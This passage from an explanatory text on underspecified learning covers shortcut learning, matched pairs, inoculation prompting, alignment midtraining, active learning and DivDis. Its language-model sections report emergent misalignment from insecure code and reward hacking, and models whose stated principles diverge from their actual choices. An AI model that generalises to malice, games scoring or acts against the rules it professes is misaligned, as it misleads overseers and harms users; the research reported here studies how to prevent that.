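Locatello and colleagues accept that real pictures may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. To test how well existing methods exploit it, they trained more than 12,000 models using six methods, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

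A little extra information can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the developer supplies two pictures and states that exactly one factor differs between them. If only the size differs, *u* and *v* both differ, so they cannot be the right factors. In 2020, Locatello and other colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing how many factors differ in each pair is enough to recover the separate factors, even without knowing which ones differ. The developer must still say which factors should affect the answer.

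### Matched pairs and relevance marks

Pairs can also settle which features matter for the label. For the customer who sorts by mould, recolouring one red square and one blue circle without changing their labels leaves only "square" as a candidate rule.

A pair of inputs can be useful even if nobody knows the right label, as long as both should get the same answer, because the developer can penalise the model for giving different answers. In the logistic regression from earlier, where colour is +1 or −1, the scores of two items that differ only in colour are twice the colour weight apart. A penalty on the squared difference pushes that weight towards zero. Augmentation generates many such pairs for changes that a program can make, such as rotating a picture.

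Other changes have to be made by a person. Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people rewrite film reviews with as few changes as possible so that a positive review became negative, or the reverse. This takes time, and editors may introduce a new shortcut, for example by adding "not" whenever they make a review negative. Cut-out birds can also introduce a shortcut, since a network might learn to use the edges left by the pasting. The method also depends on what the editor counts as a single difference. Someone who thinks in terms of colour and matching would say that repainting a square changes two things.

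Relevance marks do not require a second input. The bird photographs used for Waterbirds already had outlines around each bird, which is how Sagawa and colleagues could cut them out. A developer could use the same outlines to blank out every background. A gentler option, which Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017, is to penalise the model when its output is sensitive to anything outside the outline. In simplified form, the penalty is

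$$\lambda\sum_i\left(A_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where $A_i$ is 1 for pixels outside the outline and 0 for those inside. The derivative measures the effect of a small change to a pixel, so a model with a low penalty may still respond to a large change in the background.

Marks work only when the shortcut is in a different place from the evidence. They would help with cows on grass, but not with surgical ink drawn across a lesion or with the red squares, whose colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

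### Trial runs instead of labels: the bookshelf robot

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes an experiment that used the results of trial runs instead of labels for the shortcut. The experiment first appeared in *CUPID* (2025), which introduces a method of the same name. A robot learned from human demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. It was supposed to pull the book out horizontally unless another book was on top, in which case it should pull vertically so that the other book would not fall. The dataset contained equal numbers of both kinds of demonstration, but most horizontal pulls took place in front of one background colour and most vertical pulls in front of another.

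In the tests, the background was always white, the colour associated with horizontal pulls. The robot succeeded only 44% of the time, often pulling horizontally when there was a book on top. CUPID scored each demonstration by its estimated effect on success, using *m* trial runs:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}r_i\,e_i(d)$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if run *i* succeeded and −1 if it failed, and $e_i(d)$ measures how much demonstration *d* encouraged the robot's actions in that run. To calculate $e_i(d)$, the method estimates how much more likely each action in the run would become if training gave more weight to each step of the demonstration. It then adds up these estimates and divides the total by the length of the run. A demonstration therefore gets a low score if it encouraged the robot's actions in failed runs.

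The method traced the failures to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Filtering out half of the demonstrations left a better-balanced dataset, and a robot trained on it succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), compared with 11 of 25 before filtering. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials, but testing one trained robot does not show how much the result would vary with a new training seed.

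Agia says the method needs no supervision beyond the outcomes of the trials. Those outcomes are still outside information, because nobody could have inferred them from the demonstrations, which were all successful. Someone had to decide what counted as success and run the robot 25 times in conditions where the shortcut failed. Trials in front of the other background, or with no books on top, would have produced a different set of failures.

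Knowing which trial runs succeeded was not enough to identify why the others failed. A rival method, Demo-SCORE, also used trial runs, but trained a classifier to distinguish the situations in successful runs from those in failed ones. It attributed the failures to the book on top, which was present when the robot failed, instead of the white background that had triggered the wrong pull. Another method, DemInf, which used no trial runs, favoured the horizontal pulls because they varied less, and hardly improved the robot's performance.

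In a second task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding, and the robot learned only to slide the bin. When Agia changed the distribution of weight in the bin, which the robot could not see, the robot failed every time. When trained on data that CUPID chose, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. The data chosen for these small models also improved a much larger general-purpose robot model, so broad pretraining had not taught that model to ignore the brittle demonstrations.

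CUPID takes about as much computation as training the robot, and its scores are noisy when there are few trials. It also does not determine how many demonstrations to remove. Most importantly, rebalancing can only change the proportions of what people have already recorded. If nobody had demonstrated a vertical pull in front of a white background, removing the horizontal pulls would have left the robot with no example of what to do there.

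## Use text to tell a language model what its examples mean

The bookshelf robot learned only from demonstrations, so its developer could change what it learned only by changing the demonstrations. A language model also learns from text, so a developer can explain what the examples mean without changing them. Models trained on the same examples can then generalise differently. The explanation can go beside each example during fine-tuning, or into documents that the model trains on beforehand.

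### Spanish in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took short maths problems and rewrote the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these answers. When they then gave it requests on other subjects, it replied in Spanish and in capitals.

Suppose the developer wanted the capitals but not the Spanish. Every training answer has both, so the examples don't show which one the developer wants. Tan and colleagues left the answers unchanged but added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, to each example. The prompt was "You always speak in Spanish," which described the trait they did not want. After training, they removed the prompt, and the model replied in English, often in capitals. When they trained with a prompt about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with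 ordinary lettering.

They repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives the share of replies that had only one of the two traits when the system prompt was a neutral instruction to be concise.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | 2% | 0% |
| always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

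All three models trained on the same kind of answer, written in Spanish and in capital letters. The two traits did not always separate this cleanly. Without the request to be concise, the 75% figure fell to 35%, and the instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less strongly.

The method also works when the two traits never occur together. After training on an even mix of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues put the instruction about Spanish in front of only the Spanish answers, the trained model reliably replied in French.

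### When bad code makes a bad assistant

A more worrying case of unintended generalisation is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models also began to answer questions unrelated to code maliciously, for example by expressing hostility to humans. The training examples fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broader rule "be malicious", and the models partly learned the broader one.

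Tan and colleagues reproduced this with three datasets. One contained insecure code, and another contained reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by exploiting how it is scored. The third contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet it also made the model give some misaligned answers. They measured misalignment by asking each model eight open-ended questions 100 times each and having another model rate the answers.

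They then added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. When they removed the prompt at test time, the models gave misaligned answers far less often for all three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code, exploited scoring rules and preferred unpopular things, so they had learned the narrow behaviour without most of the broad misalignment.

This may explain why Betley and colleagues had found that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if the user in each example asked for the code for teaching purposes. Tan and colleagues confirmed that models trained on those examples still write insecure code. They also found that the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought out some misaligned answers from these models, but not from the original model. The teaching context therefore seems to work the same way as their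 instruction.

### Why asking for the unwanted trait helps

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. The usual training loss for a recorded word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. The push on the word's score is then

$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial s}=1-p$$

where *s* is the score that the model converts into a probability. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance to starting its answer in Spanish. The push towards Spanish is 0.99. If the instruction raises that chance to 99%, the push falls to 0.01. The capitals are as surprising as before, so training still teaches them.

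On this account, an instruction should work only if the model already connects it with the trait. To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers alone. If the instruction during this second stage was neutral, the model afterwards spoke German even as Bob, but if it was "You are Alice", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, using Alice's name in the second did not prevent the model from speaking German as Bob. In another version, where Alice used capitals and Bob spoke Spanish, Alice's name had a weaker effect than Bob's, so learned associations do not all work equally well.

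The content of the system prompt matters, so the model's behaviour cannot be fully explained by it learning to misbehave only when a system prompt is present. For the insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a nearly identical one that left them out did not.

But the wording can matter in ways that are hard to predict. "You are malicious" removed nearly all the misaligned answers, while "You are evil" removed far fewer. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 picked up a liking for owls from lists of numbers that an owl-loving copy of it had written. An instruction to love owls prevented this, and an instruction to hate owls worked just as well, but an instruction to love birds did not. In this case, the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the meaning of the sentence.

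The unwanted trait also remains in the model. Models trained on insecure code with the protective prompt still readily gave misaligned answers when prompted with "You are evil", and gave some even when prompted with "You write secure code". A developer who cannot control what users write therefore cannot rely on the method to remove a behaviour.

### Documents that explain the examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Chloe Li, Nevan Wichers and colleagues (2026) put the explanation into documents instead of adding an instruction to every example. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Midtraining is training on ordinary documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of behaviour.

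In an experiment on cheese preferences, one copy of a model trains on documents that link its taste in cheese to affordability, and another trains on documents that link the same taste to support for America. Both then train on the same examples of an assistant preferring cream cheese. The first copy should come to favour affordability in general, and the second should become more pro-American.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, but only approximately, because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable. They used six models, with and without each set of documents and with and without the cheese examples. These controls matter because documents about America might make a model more pro-American even without the cheese examples.

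To isolate what the documents add to the meaning of the examples, they calculated an interaction. If *T* is the strength of the value, *D* means documents and *E* means examples, it is

$$T(D,E)-T(\text{no }D,E)-T(D,\text{no }E)+T(\text{no }D,\text{no }E)$$

Suppose the documents alone raise *T* by 0.2, the examples alone raise it by 0.1, and both together raise it by 0.3. The interaction is zero, because the two effects simply add up. It is positive only if the examples do more for a model that has seen the documents. The results were mixed:

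| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve values are clearly above zero, one is marginal, and five could be due to chance. In OLMo, Qwen and Nemo, the copies trained on the documents about America were more pro-American without the cheese examples than with them. The documents can therefore change how a model generalises from its examples, but in these models the effect was small and unreliable. Each result also comes from a single training run.

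Chloe Li and colleagues got stronger results on a test of harmful behaviour by models that act as agents. The table shows the share of misaligned behaviour they reported for two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The figures in brackets are Baines and colleagues' measurements of the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary instruction training only | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
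| plus examples of good behaviour | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| plus documents and the same examples | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

The documents helped Qwen2.5 greatly and Qwen3 only slightly. Baines and colleagues then replaced 2% of the good examples with examples of the opposite behaviour. Misalignment in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, and from 44% to 65% without them. With the documents and 20% bad examples, it was 67%, the same as for a model that never had the documents or the good examples. The original paper had reported that the documents made a model more resistant than this. But in the plot behind that claim, misalignment is already about 50% with no bad examples, which leaves it little room to rise. The same paper reports 5% for that condition elsewhere.

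### A dispatcher with two possible motives

For their main experiments, Baines and colleagues invented a world called Dispatch, in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk could choose the cheapest crew or follow a set of fairness rules called the Charter, none of which involves cost. To qualify under the Charter, a crew must have enough skill, hold any specialty the voyage needs and have completed fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties.

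In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has skill 5 and charges 405 coins in total. The next cheapest crew charges 510, and none of the other four crews has a skill above 3, so a model with either motive would choose Kest. The developer can collect thousands of such examples without learning which motive the model has acquired, just as more red squares could not show whether a model sorts by colour or shape.

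Baines and colleagues trained one copy of each model on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, one on documents about clerks who save money, and a control copy on unrelated documents. Every copy then received ordinary instruction training, followed by training on the same 8,192 ambiguous examples. The researchers tested the copies on voyages where the two motives select different crews. The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents. In the last two columns, 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) contradicted the documents in that row. For the control, those 164 examples favoured the motive opposed to the one in the column heading.

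| Documents | Follows Charter, all examples ambiguous | Chooses cheapest, all examples ambiguous | Follows Charter, 164 examples against it | Chooses cheapest, 164 examples against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | | 13% | |
| saving money | | 92% | | 46% |
| unrelated | 37% | 55% | 5% | 9% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined the model's motive. Replacing 164 examples cut the share of choices that followed the Charter from 90% to 13%, and the share that followed the motive of saving money from 92% to 46%.

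Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal in both directions, which is slightly too strong. In their full results, the money-saving model still chose the cheapest crew more often (46%) than the Charter's crew (38%), and far more often than the control did. But this result may be a quirk of one training run. In Gemma 3 27B, the money-saving model chose the cheapest crew only 17% of the time after the same change, compared with 11% for the control.

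More documents did not help much. With a billion tokens about the Charter instead of 190 million, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 17% of the time after the conflicting examples. The documents had no effect on the smallest model tested, which had four billion parameters, even when the examples were ambiguous.

A developer who only talked to the model could easily miss the change. After the 164 conflicting examples, the Charter model could still recite the rules, and its answers expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before. Only its choices of crew had changed. It now followed the Charter less often as the Charter's crew became more expensive, whereas price hardly affected the choices of the model with only ambiguous examples.

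### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers also hope that documents will teach behaviour that no example shows. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning examples in which the model always followed the Charter, but only five of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew ever decided the answer. The other two appeared only in the documents. On voyages that depended on those two rules, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped, but neither model learned to apply the two rules reliably.

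About half of the documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the rules, and much of the benefit came from these examples. Baines and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on documents with worked examples and then fine-tuned it on ambiguous data, after which it followed the Charter 65% of the time. The rate was 37% when the same amount of text only described the rules, and 22% for the control. Documents therefore help less with behaviour that developers cannot demonstrate, which is where developers need them most.

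Fine-tuning can even weaken a rule that it never contradicts. In a second setting, the models were trained on documents about an invented programming language, "Python 4", with rules such as ending lines in two semicolons and writing logical operators in capitals. Fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, most of them Python 4 solutions, raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of the four demonstrated rules from 76% to 91%, but its use of four other rules, which the solutions never needed, fell from 75% to 50%.

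The effect of the documents also depends on the later training method. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Baines and colleagues tried this on ambiguous voyages with a version of Gemma 4, and the Charter documents raised the rate of following the Charter by only 8 percentage points over the control. After ordinary fine-tuning, their main text reports a gain of 34 points, but their full results give 40% against 20%, a gain of 20 points. When the model could reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

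Baines and colleagues cite two papers that disagree about how well such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that benefits from documents about a model's principles could persist through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) that the effects tended to disappear during training on reasoning. Dispatch is a simple setting with mostly one run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods than the published ones.

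### A new word for bad behaviour

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined the two approaches. They worried that an ordinary system prompt carries meanings the developer does not control, so they added a new word to the model's vocabulary and used documents to give it a meaning. According to the documents, the word marks a quarantine mode in which AI systems may misbehave for research purposes, and the same systems behave well outside that mode.

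They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents and then on 18,447 examples of risky medical, financial and sporting advice. Each example had a system prompt containing the new word. When they tested the model without the word, 21% of its answers to new questions of the same kind were misaligned, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but not the documents. On broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. When the risky advice was also in German or Shakespearean English, the model still picked up the style.

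But inoculation prompting without special documents did better on risky advice, did about as well on the broader tests, and generally preserved the styles better. The documents had an advantage in one reinforcement-learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice. The model with the most varied documents stayed safe in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When training also rewarded following formatting instructions, prompting was again more effective.

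The new word did not confine the behaviour as intended. O'Brien and colleagues tested the model with ordinary English words in place of the special one:

| System prompt at test time | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| an AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| an AI assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| an AI assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| an AI assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

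None of these prompts had produced more than 2% misalignment before the model trained on risky advice, so their wording alone did not cause the misalignment. Training had linked the risky advice to a range of similar contexts.

The right amount of text was also hard to find. In a separate series of training runs, misalignment on risky advice was lowest (26%) with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with enough repetition, the descriptions of bad behaviour become more prominent than the condition attached to them. The settings they tuned for the 120-billion-parameter model did not work consistently for a 30-billion-parameter model and reduced only the broader misalignment in a 550-billion-parameter one.

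Part of the safety documents' effect may come simply from marking the training examples as a separate context. Documents unrelated to safety, in which the new word made a model talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing, also reduced misalignment, by an average of 9 points on risky advice and 13 on the broader tests. These reductions were smaller than those from the safety documents.

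### Why 164 examples outweighed the documents

With only ambiguous examples, "follow the Charter" and "choose the cheapest crew" fit the data equally well, and the documents could break the tie. When 164 of the 8,192 examples conflicted with the Charter, only "choose the cheapest crew" fit them all.

As with the red circles, a few cases on which the rules disagree can outweigh a strong initial preference. Suppose the documents make the Charter a million times more likely than the cheapest-crew rule, and the learner expects the correct rule to match 98% of the recorded choices. Each conflicting example favours the cheapest-crew rule by at least 49 to 1, so four of them outweigh the documents.

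Real models do not calculate odds this way. Baines and colleagues used 80% ambiguous examples, 10% that favoured the Charter and 10% that favoured the cheapest crew. The last two groups should have cancelled out, so that the documents determined how the models generalised. Instead, the documents lost most of their effect. The models may have learned to imitate the mixture of examples, which neither a motive to follow the Charter nor a motive to choose the cheapest crew would explain.

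The results can also be read as encouraging, because a few good examples have as much effect as a few bad ones. The next table gives the share of choices that followed the Charter when the 164 examples agreed with it.

| Model | Neither | Charter documents only | 164 Charter examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 65% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 75% | 85% | 91% |
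| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% | 90% | 77% | 92% |

The 164 examples had about as much effect as 50 million tokens of documents in the smallest of these models and more than 190 million in the next smallest. The documents did better only in GLM-4.5-Air. A developer who already knows the right answer in cases where the motives conflict should therefore include some of those cases in the fine-tuning data. Searching the existing data for cases that favour the wrong motive is also worthwhile, since a small number can undo the documents' effect.

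Text is most useful for choosing between rules that fit the examples equally well, and for giving a model some chance of handling cases that nobody thought to demonstrate. The developer should then test the model's choices, because its account of its own motives can stay the same while its behaviour changes. If the developer does not know which motive is right, neither the text nor the tests will help, and the developer has to ask the people who will use the model.

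## Ask a person the questions that separate the remaining rules

Customers asked to state the rule they want may answer vaguely, because few of them think about red circles until they see one. They usually find it easier to say which bin a particular item belongs in. Each answer eliminates the candidate rules that disagree with it, so the developer should ask about the items whose labels eliminate the most.

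### How much an answer can tell

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve a list of equally likely rules. Picking one rule out of *k* therefore takes at least log₂ *k* answers, which is two for four rules and ten for a thousand. If *p* is the total probability of the candidate rules that output 1 for some item, a correct label for that item provides on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. Two of the four rules output 1 for a red circle, so *p* is 1/2 and the label is worth one bit. All four output 1 for a red square, so *p* is 1 and the label is worth nothing.

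The minimum number of questions is not always enough. Suppose exactly one of 16 kinds of mushroom is poisonous. Someone who can ask an expert whether the poisonous kind is in a group of eight, then four, and so on, will find it in four questions. Someone who can ask about only one kind at a time may need 15, because the first answer provides only 0.34 bits on average. Wrong answers also increase the number of questions needed. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each provides at most 0.53 bits, and picking one rule out of a thousand takes at least 19 answers instead of ten.

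Knowing how the model will be used can reduce the number of questions, because the developer does not need to separate rules that behave alike in deployment. For example, a customer whose factory makes red circles but no blue squares needs to answer only one question.

### Letting a pretrained model pick the examples

In active learning, the model selects which unlabelled examples a person should label. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether this could reveal which task people had in mind. Their opening example is a set of red squares and blue circles, which can be sorted by colour or by shape. They trained a model on a few labelled examples, then had it select examples from a larger unlabelled pool, choosing those where its most probable label had the lowest probability. They added the correct labels, retrained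 the model and repeated these steps.

The logistic regression from the red squares example shows why this can work. With equal weights for colour and shape, the model gives a red circle a 50% chance of having the label 1, so it selects red circles first. It may do so even when it strongly favours one rule. If the programmer codes shape as +2 and −2, the model might be 95% confident that a red circle has the label 0, but it would be more than 99% confident about a red square. The model could still select a blurred photograph of a red square before either of these, although the photograph's label would not separate the rules.

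Tamkin and colleagues compared this method with choosing examples at random. On Waterbirds, the model selected far more pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds than random choice would. Its accuracy on a balanced set of pictures was 11 percentage points higher, and it matched the final accuracy of random choice with a fifth of the labels. The gains on the other datasets were smaller:

| Task | Gain in accuracy over random choice | Reduction in labels needed |
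|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| animals in wildlife-camera photographs | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| whether a photograph contains a person | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| star ratings of Amazon reviews | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

Image models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and sometimes did worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model separate features for things like the bird and the background. As evidence, they found that a linear classifier could distinguish the four combinations of bird and background much better using a pretrained model's features. A model without such features has little basis for treating a mismatched picture as unusual.

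Later research moved from selecting examples to asking questions in words. In 2023, Belinda Li, Tamkin and colleagues had language models interview people about their preferences. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote unprompted, and the interviews raised considerations the participants had not thought of.

### Training rules to disagree, then choosing one

A single model represents only one rule, and its confidence is an indirect sign of where other rules would disagree with it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) looks for the other rules directly. Its method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution.

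1. Train one network with several heads, which are final layers that each turn the network's shared features into an answer. Every head must fit the training labels, but the heads should give unrelated answers on the unlabelled inputs.
2. Rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' answers differ, and have a person label the top few.
3. Keep the head that gets the most of those labels right.

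For heads $f_i$ with answers $\hat y_i$, the training loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the training data. The middle term is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled inputs, or how well one head's answer predicts the other's. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled input the same answer, by keeping its mix of answers close to an expected mix *p*(*y*). The λs set the strength of the last two terms.

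DivDis penalises mutual information between the heads' answers rather than rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answer on the new inputs would disagree completely while using the same features. Their mutual information would be as high as if they agreed. If the unlabelled set contains equal shares of the four kinds of item, "red" and "square" agree half the time and have no mutual information, so DivDis should find these two rules. Labelling one red circle is then enough to choose between them.

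To test this, Lee and colleagues removed every training example that contradicted the shortcut. In their version of Waterbirds, all the waterbirds in training were on water and all the landbirds were on land. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, with DivDis using two heads and 16 labels. The CelebA rows list the attribute to predict, then the shortcut.

| Task | Guessing | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
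|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractive, smiling | 50.0% | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 50.0% | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy make-up, big lips | 50.0% | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MNLI | 33.3% | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The comparison favours DivDis, because the other two methods had neither the unlabelled pictures nor the 16 labels. In a fairer test, DivDis with four extra labels still did better than either of two methods that learned directly from 128. When the pictures combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle, one label was enough to choose the better head if the heads disagreed on the labelled input. When the inputs were chosen at random, it took about 32 labels.

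Lee and colleagues also prove how many random labels are enough. With *N* heads and a gap of Δ between the error rates of the best two, this many labels will identify the best head with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$m=\frac{2(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

If two heads differ in accuracy by 50 percentage points, 36 labels are enough to pick the better one with 95% confidence. If they differ by 10 points, it takes 877 labels, but picking the wrong head then does less harm.

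DivDis brought smaller gains on chest X-rays, where the shortcut occurred naturally. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in their chest, so a model could recognise the treatment instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, Lee and colleagues measured how often a model ranked an X-ray showing the disease above one that did not. Ordinary training scored 0.717 and DivDis scored 0.737.

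### When the wanted rule is not on the list

By asking questions, a developer can only choose among the rules that the learner has found. If the wanted rule is "red and square" and the two heads have learned "red" and "square", neither head is right. If the developer asks about eight red circles and eight blue squares, the customer labels all 16 as 0, and each head gets eight right. A developer who only compares the heads will pick one anyway, so it is important to check the winner's score too. A winner that gets half the answers wrong is a sign that the list of rules is incomplete.

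DivDis missed some rules when Lee and colleagues tested it on Teney and colleagues' collages of four small pictures, in which any one picture predicts the label. With two heads, the best head for the vehicle picture was 51.5% accurate on vehicles alone, barely better than guessing. Four heads raised this only to 53.4%, although a model trained directly on the vehicles reached 68.7%. Asking a person which head to keep therefore could not have produced a good vehicle classifier.

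The developer can add heads, but cannot be sure how many are enough. A better use of the answers may be to add them to the training data. The labels for a red circle and a blue square then rule out both "red" and "square", and a retrained model can learn "red and square" even though no head had represented it.

### Robots that ask about what a demonstration left out

A person's examples can seem to show that a feature doesn't matter when the person has just neglected it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from these examples whether the person doesn't care how close the arm gets to the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

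Their model of the demonstrations shows where the ambiguity comes from. Let $\phi_i(\tau)$ be the total of feature *i*, such as distance from the laptop, along a path τ. Let $\theta_i$ be how much the person cares about that feature and $\beta_i$ how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. The probability of demonstrating the path is then

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

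If either $\beta_i$ or $\theta_i$ is zero, the feature drops out of the sum. Indifference and inattention therefore produce the same demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. To decide what counts as a lot, they simulate people who control each feature and people who ignore it, and record the variance in each case. They then find the set of neglected features that best explains the real demonstrations. For example, suppose the variance of the distance to the laptop is usually about 1 when people control it and 9 when they ignore it. With ten demonstrations and both explanations equally likely beforehand, a standard chi-squared calculation shows that people more likely ignored the distance if its variance is above about 2.5.

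Irrelevant features also vary a lot, and a robot that asked about every fork on the table would waste people's time. Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge each feature separately. It keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to often lead to a clearly bad outcome. In their simulation of the coffee task, this filter is meant to reduce eight features to four, and so the possible sets of neglected features from 256 to 16. The robot then names what it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

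Both steps can miss a feature that matters. If the laptop stood in the same far corner during every demonstration, its distance would vary little, and the variance test could treat that distance as settled. The language model's filter relies on what most people want, so the robot would not ask an owner with unusual wishes about them. Merker and colleagues suggest letting the robot first ask whether an uncertain feature matters at all. They also acknowledge that their method treats attention as fixed during a session and assumes that features vary independently, although real features are often correlated.

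Twelve people tried the method with a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they got either no guidance, a view of the path the robot would currently take, or a sentence naming the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues then measured the change in the quality of the robot's preferred paths, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst test paths. Naming the feature raised quality by 0.021. Quality fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people saw the robot's path.

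Most of this small advantage came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations, giving more weight to the feature it had named. Without this weighting, quality fell by 0.017 even in the group that had heard the explanation. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The sentence changed what people reported concentrating on but did not reduce their workload, and as many people preferred seeing the robot's path as preferred the explanation. The experimenters also told everyone what mattered and always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could tell if a person was indifferent to a feature or had neglected it.

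### Choosing between two paths

Someone who struggled with the first demonstrations may find it hard to give another. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot show the person two paths and ask which is better. The robot starts with confident estimates of how much the features settled by the demonstrations matter, uncertain estimates for the features they neglected, and near certainty that the irrelevant features do not matter. It then picks the pair of paths for which it expects the most informative answer. If it also tells the person to judge the paths only by the neglected features, comparing two paths that are alike in those features provides no information, just like another red square.

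In simulation, starting this way gave paths that scored 13% higher after five questions than a standard method that took the demonstrations at face value. In a study with 12 people, the better starting point and the explanation each improved the results, and using both worked best. Participants also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation. Again, the robot received the correct list of neglected features instead of working it out, and the flawed demonstrations were simulated.

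If the robot wrongly classes a settled feature as neglected in that list, it discards what it had learned about that feature and needs more answers to relearn it. Questions that concentrate on one feature also don't show how to weigh it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explained questions improved the results at first, but the results got worse as the robot asked more of them. One participant similarly wondered how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the questions once the neglected feature is clearer, but have not tested this with people.

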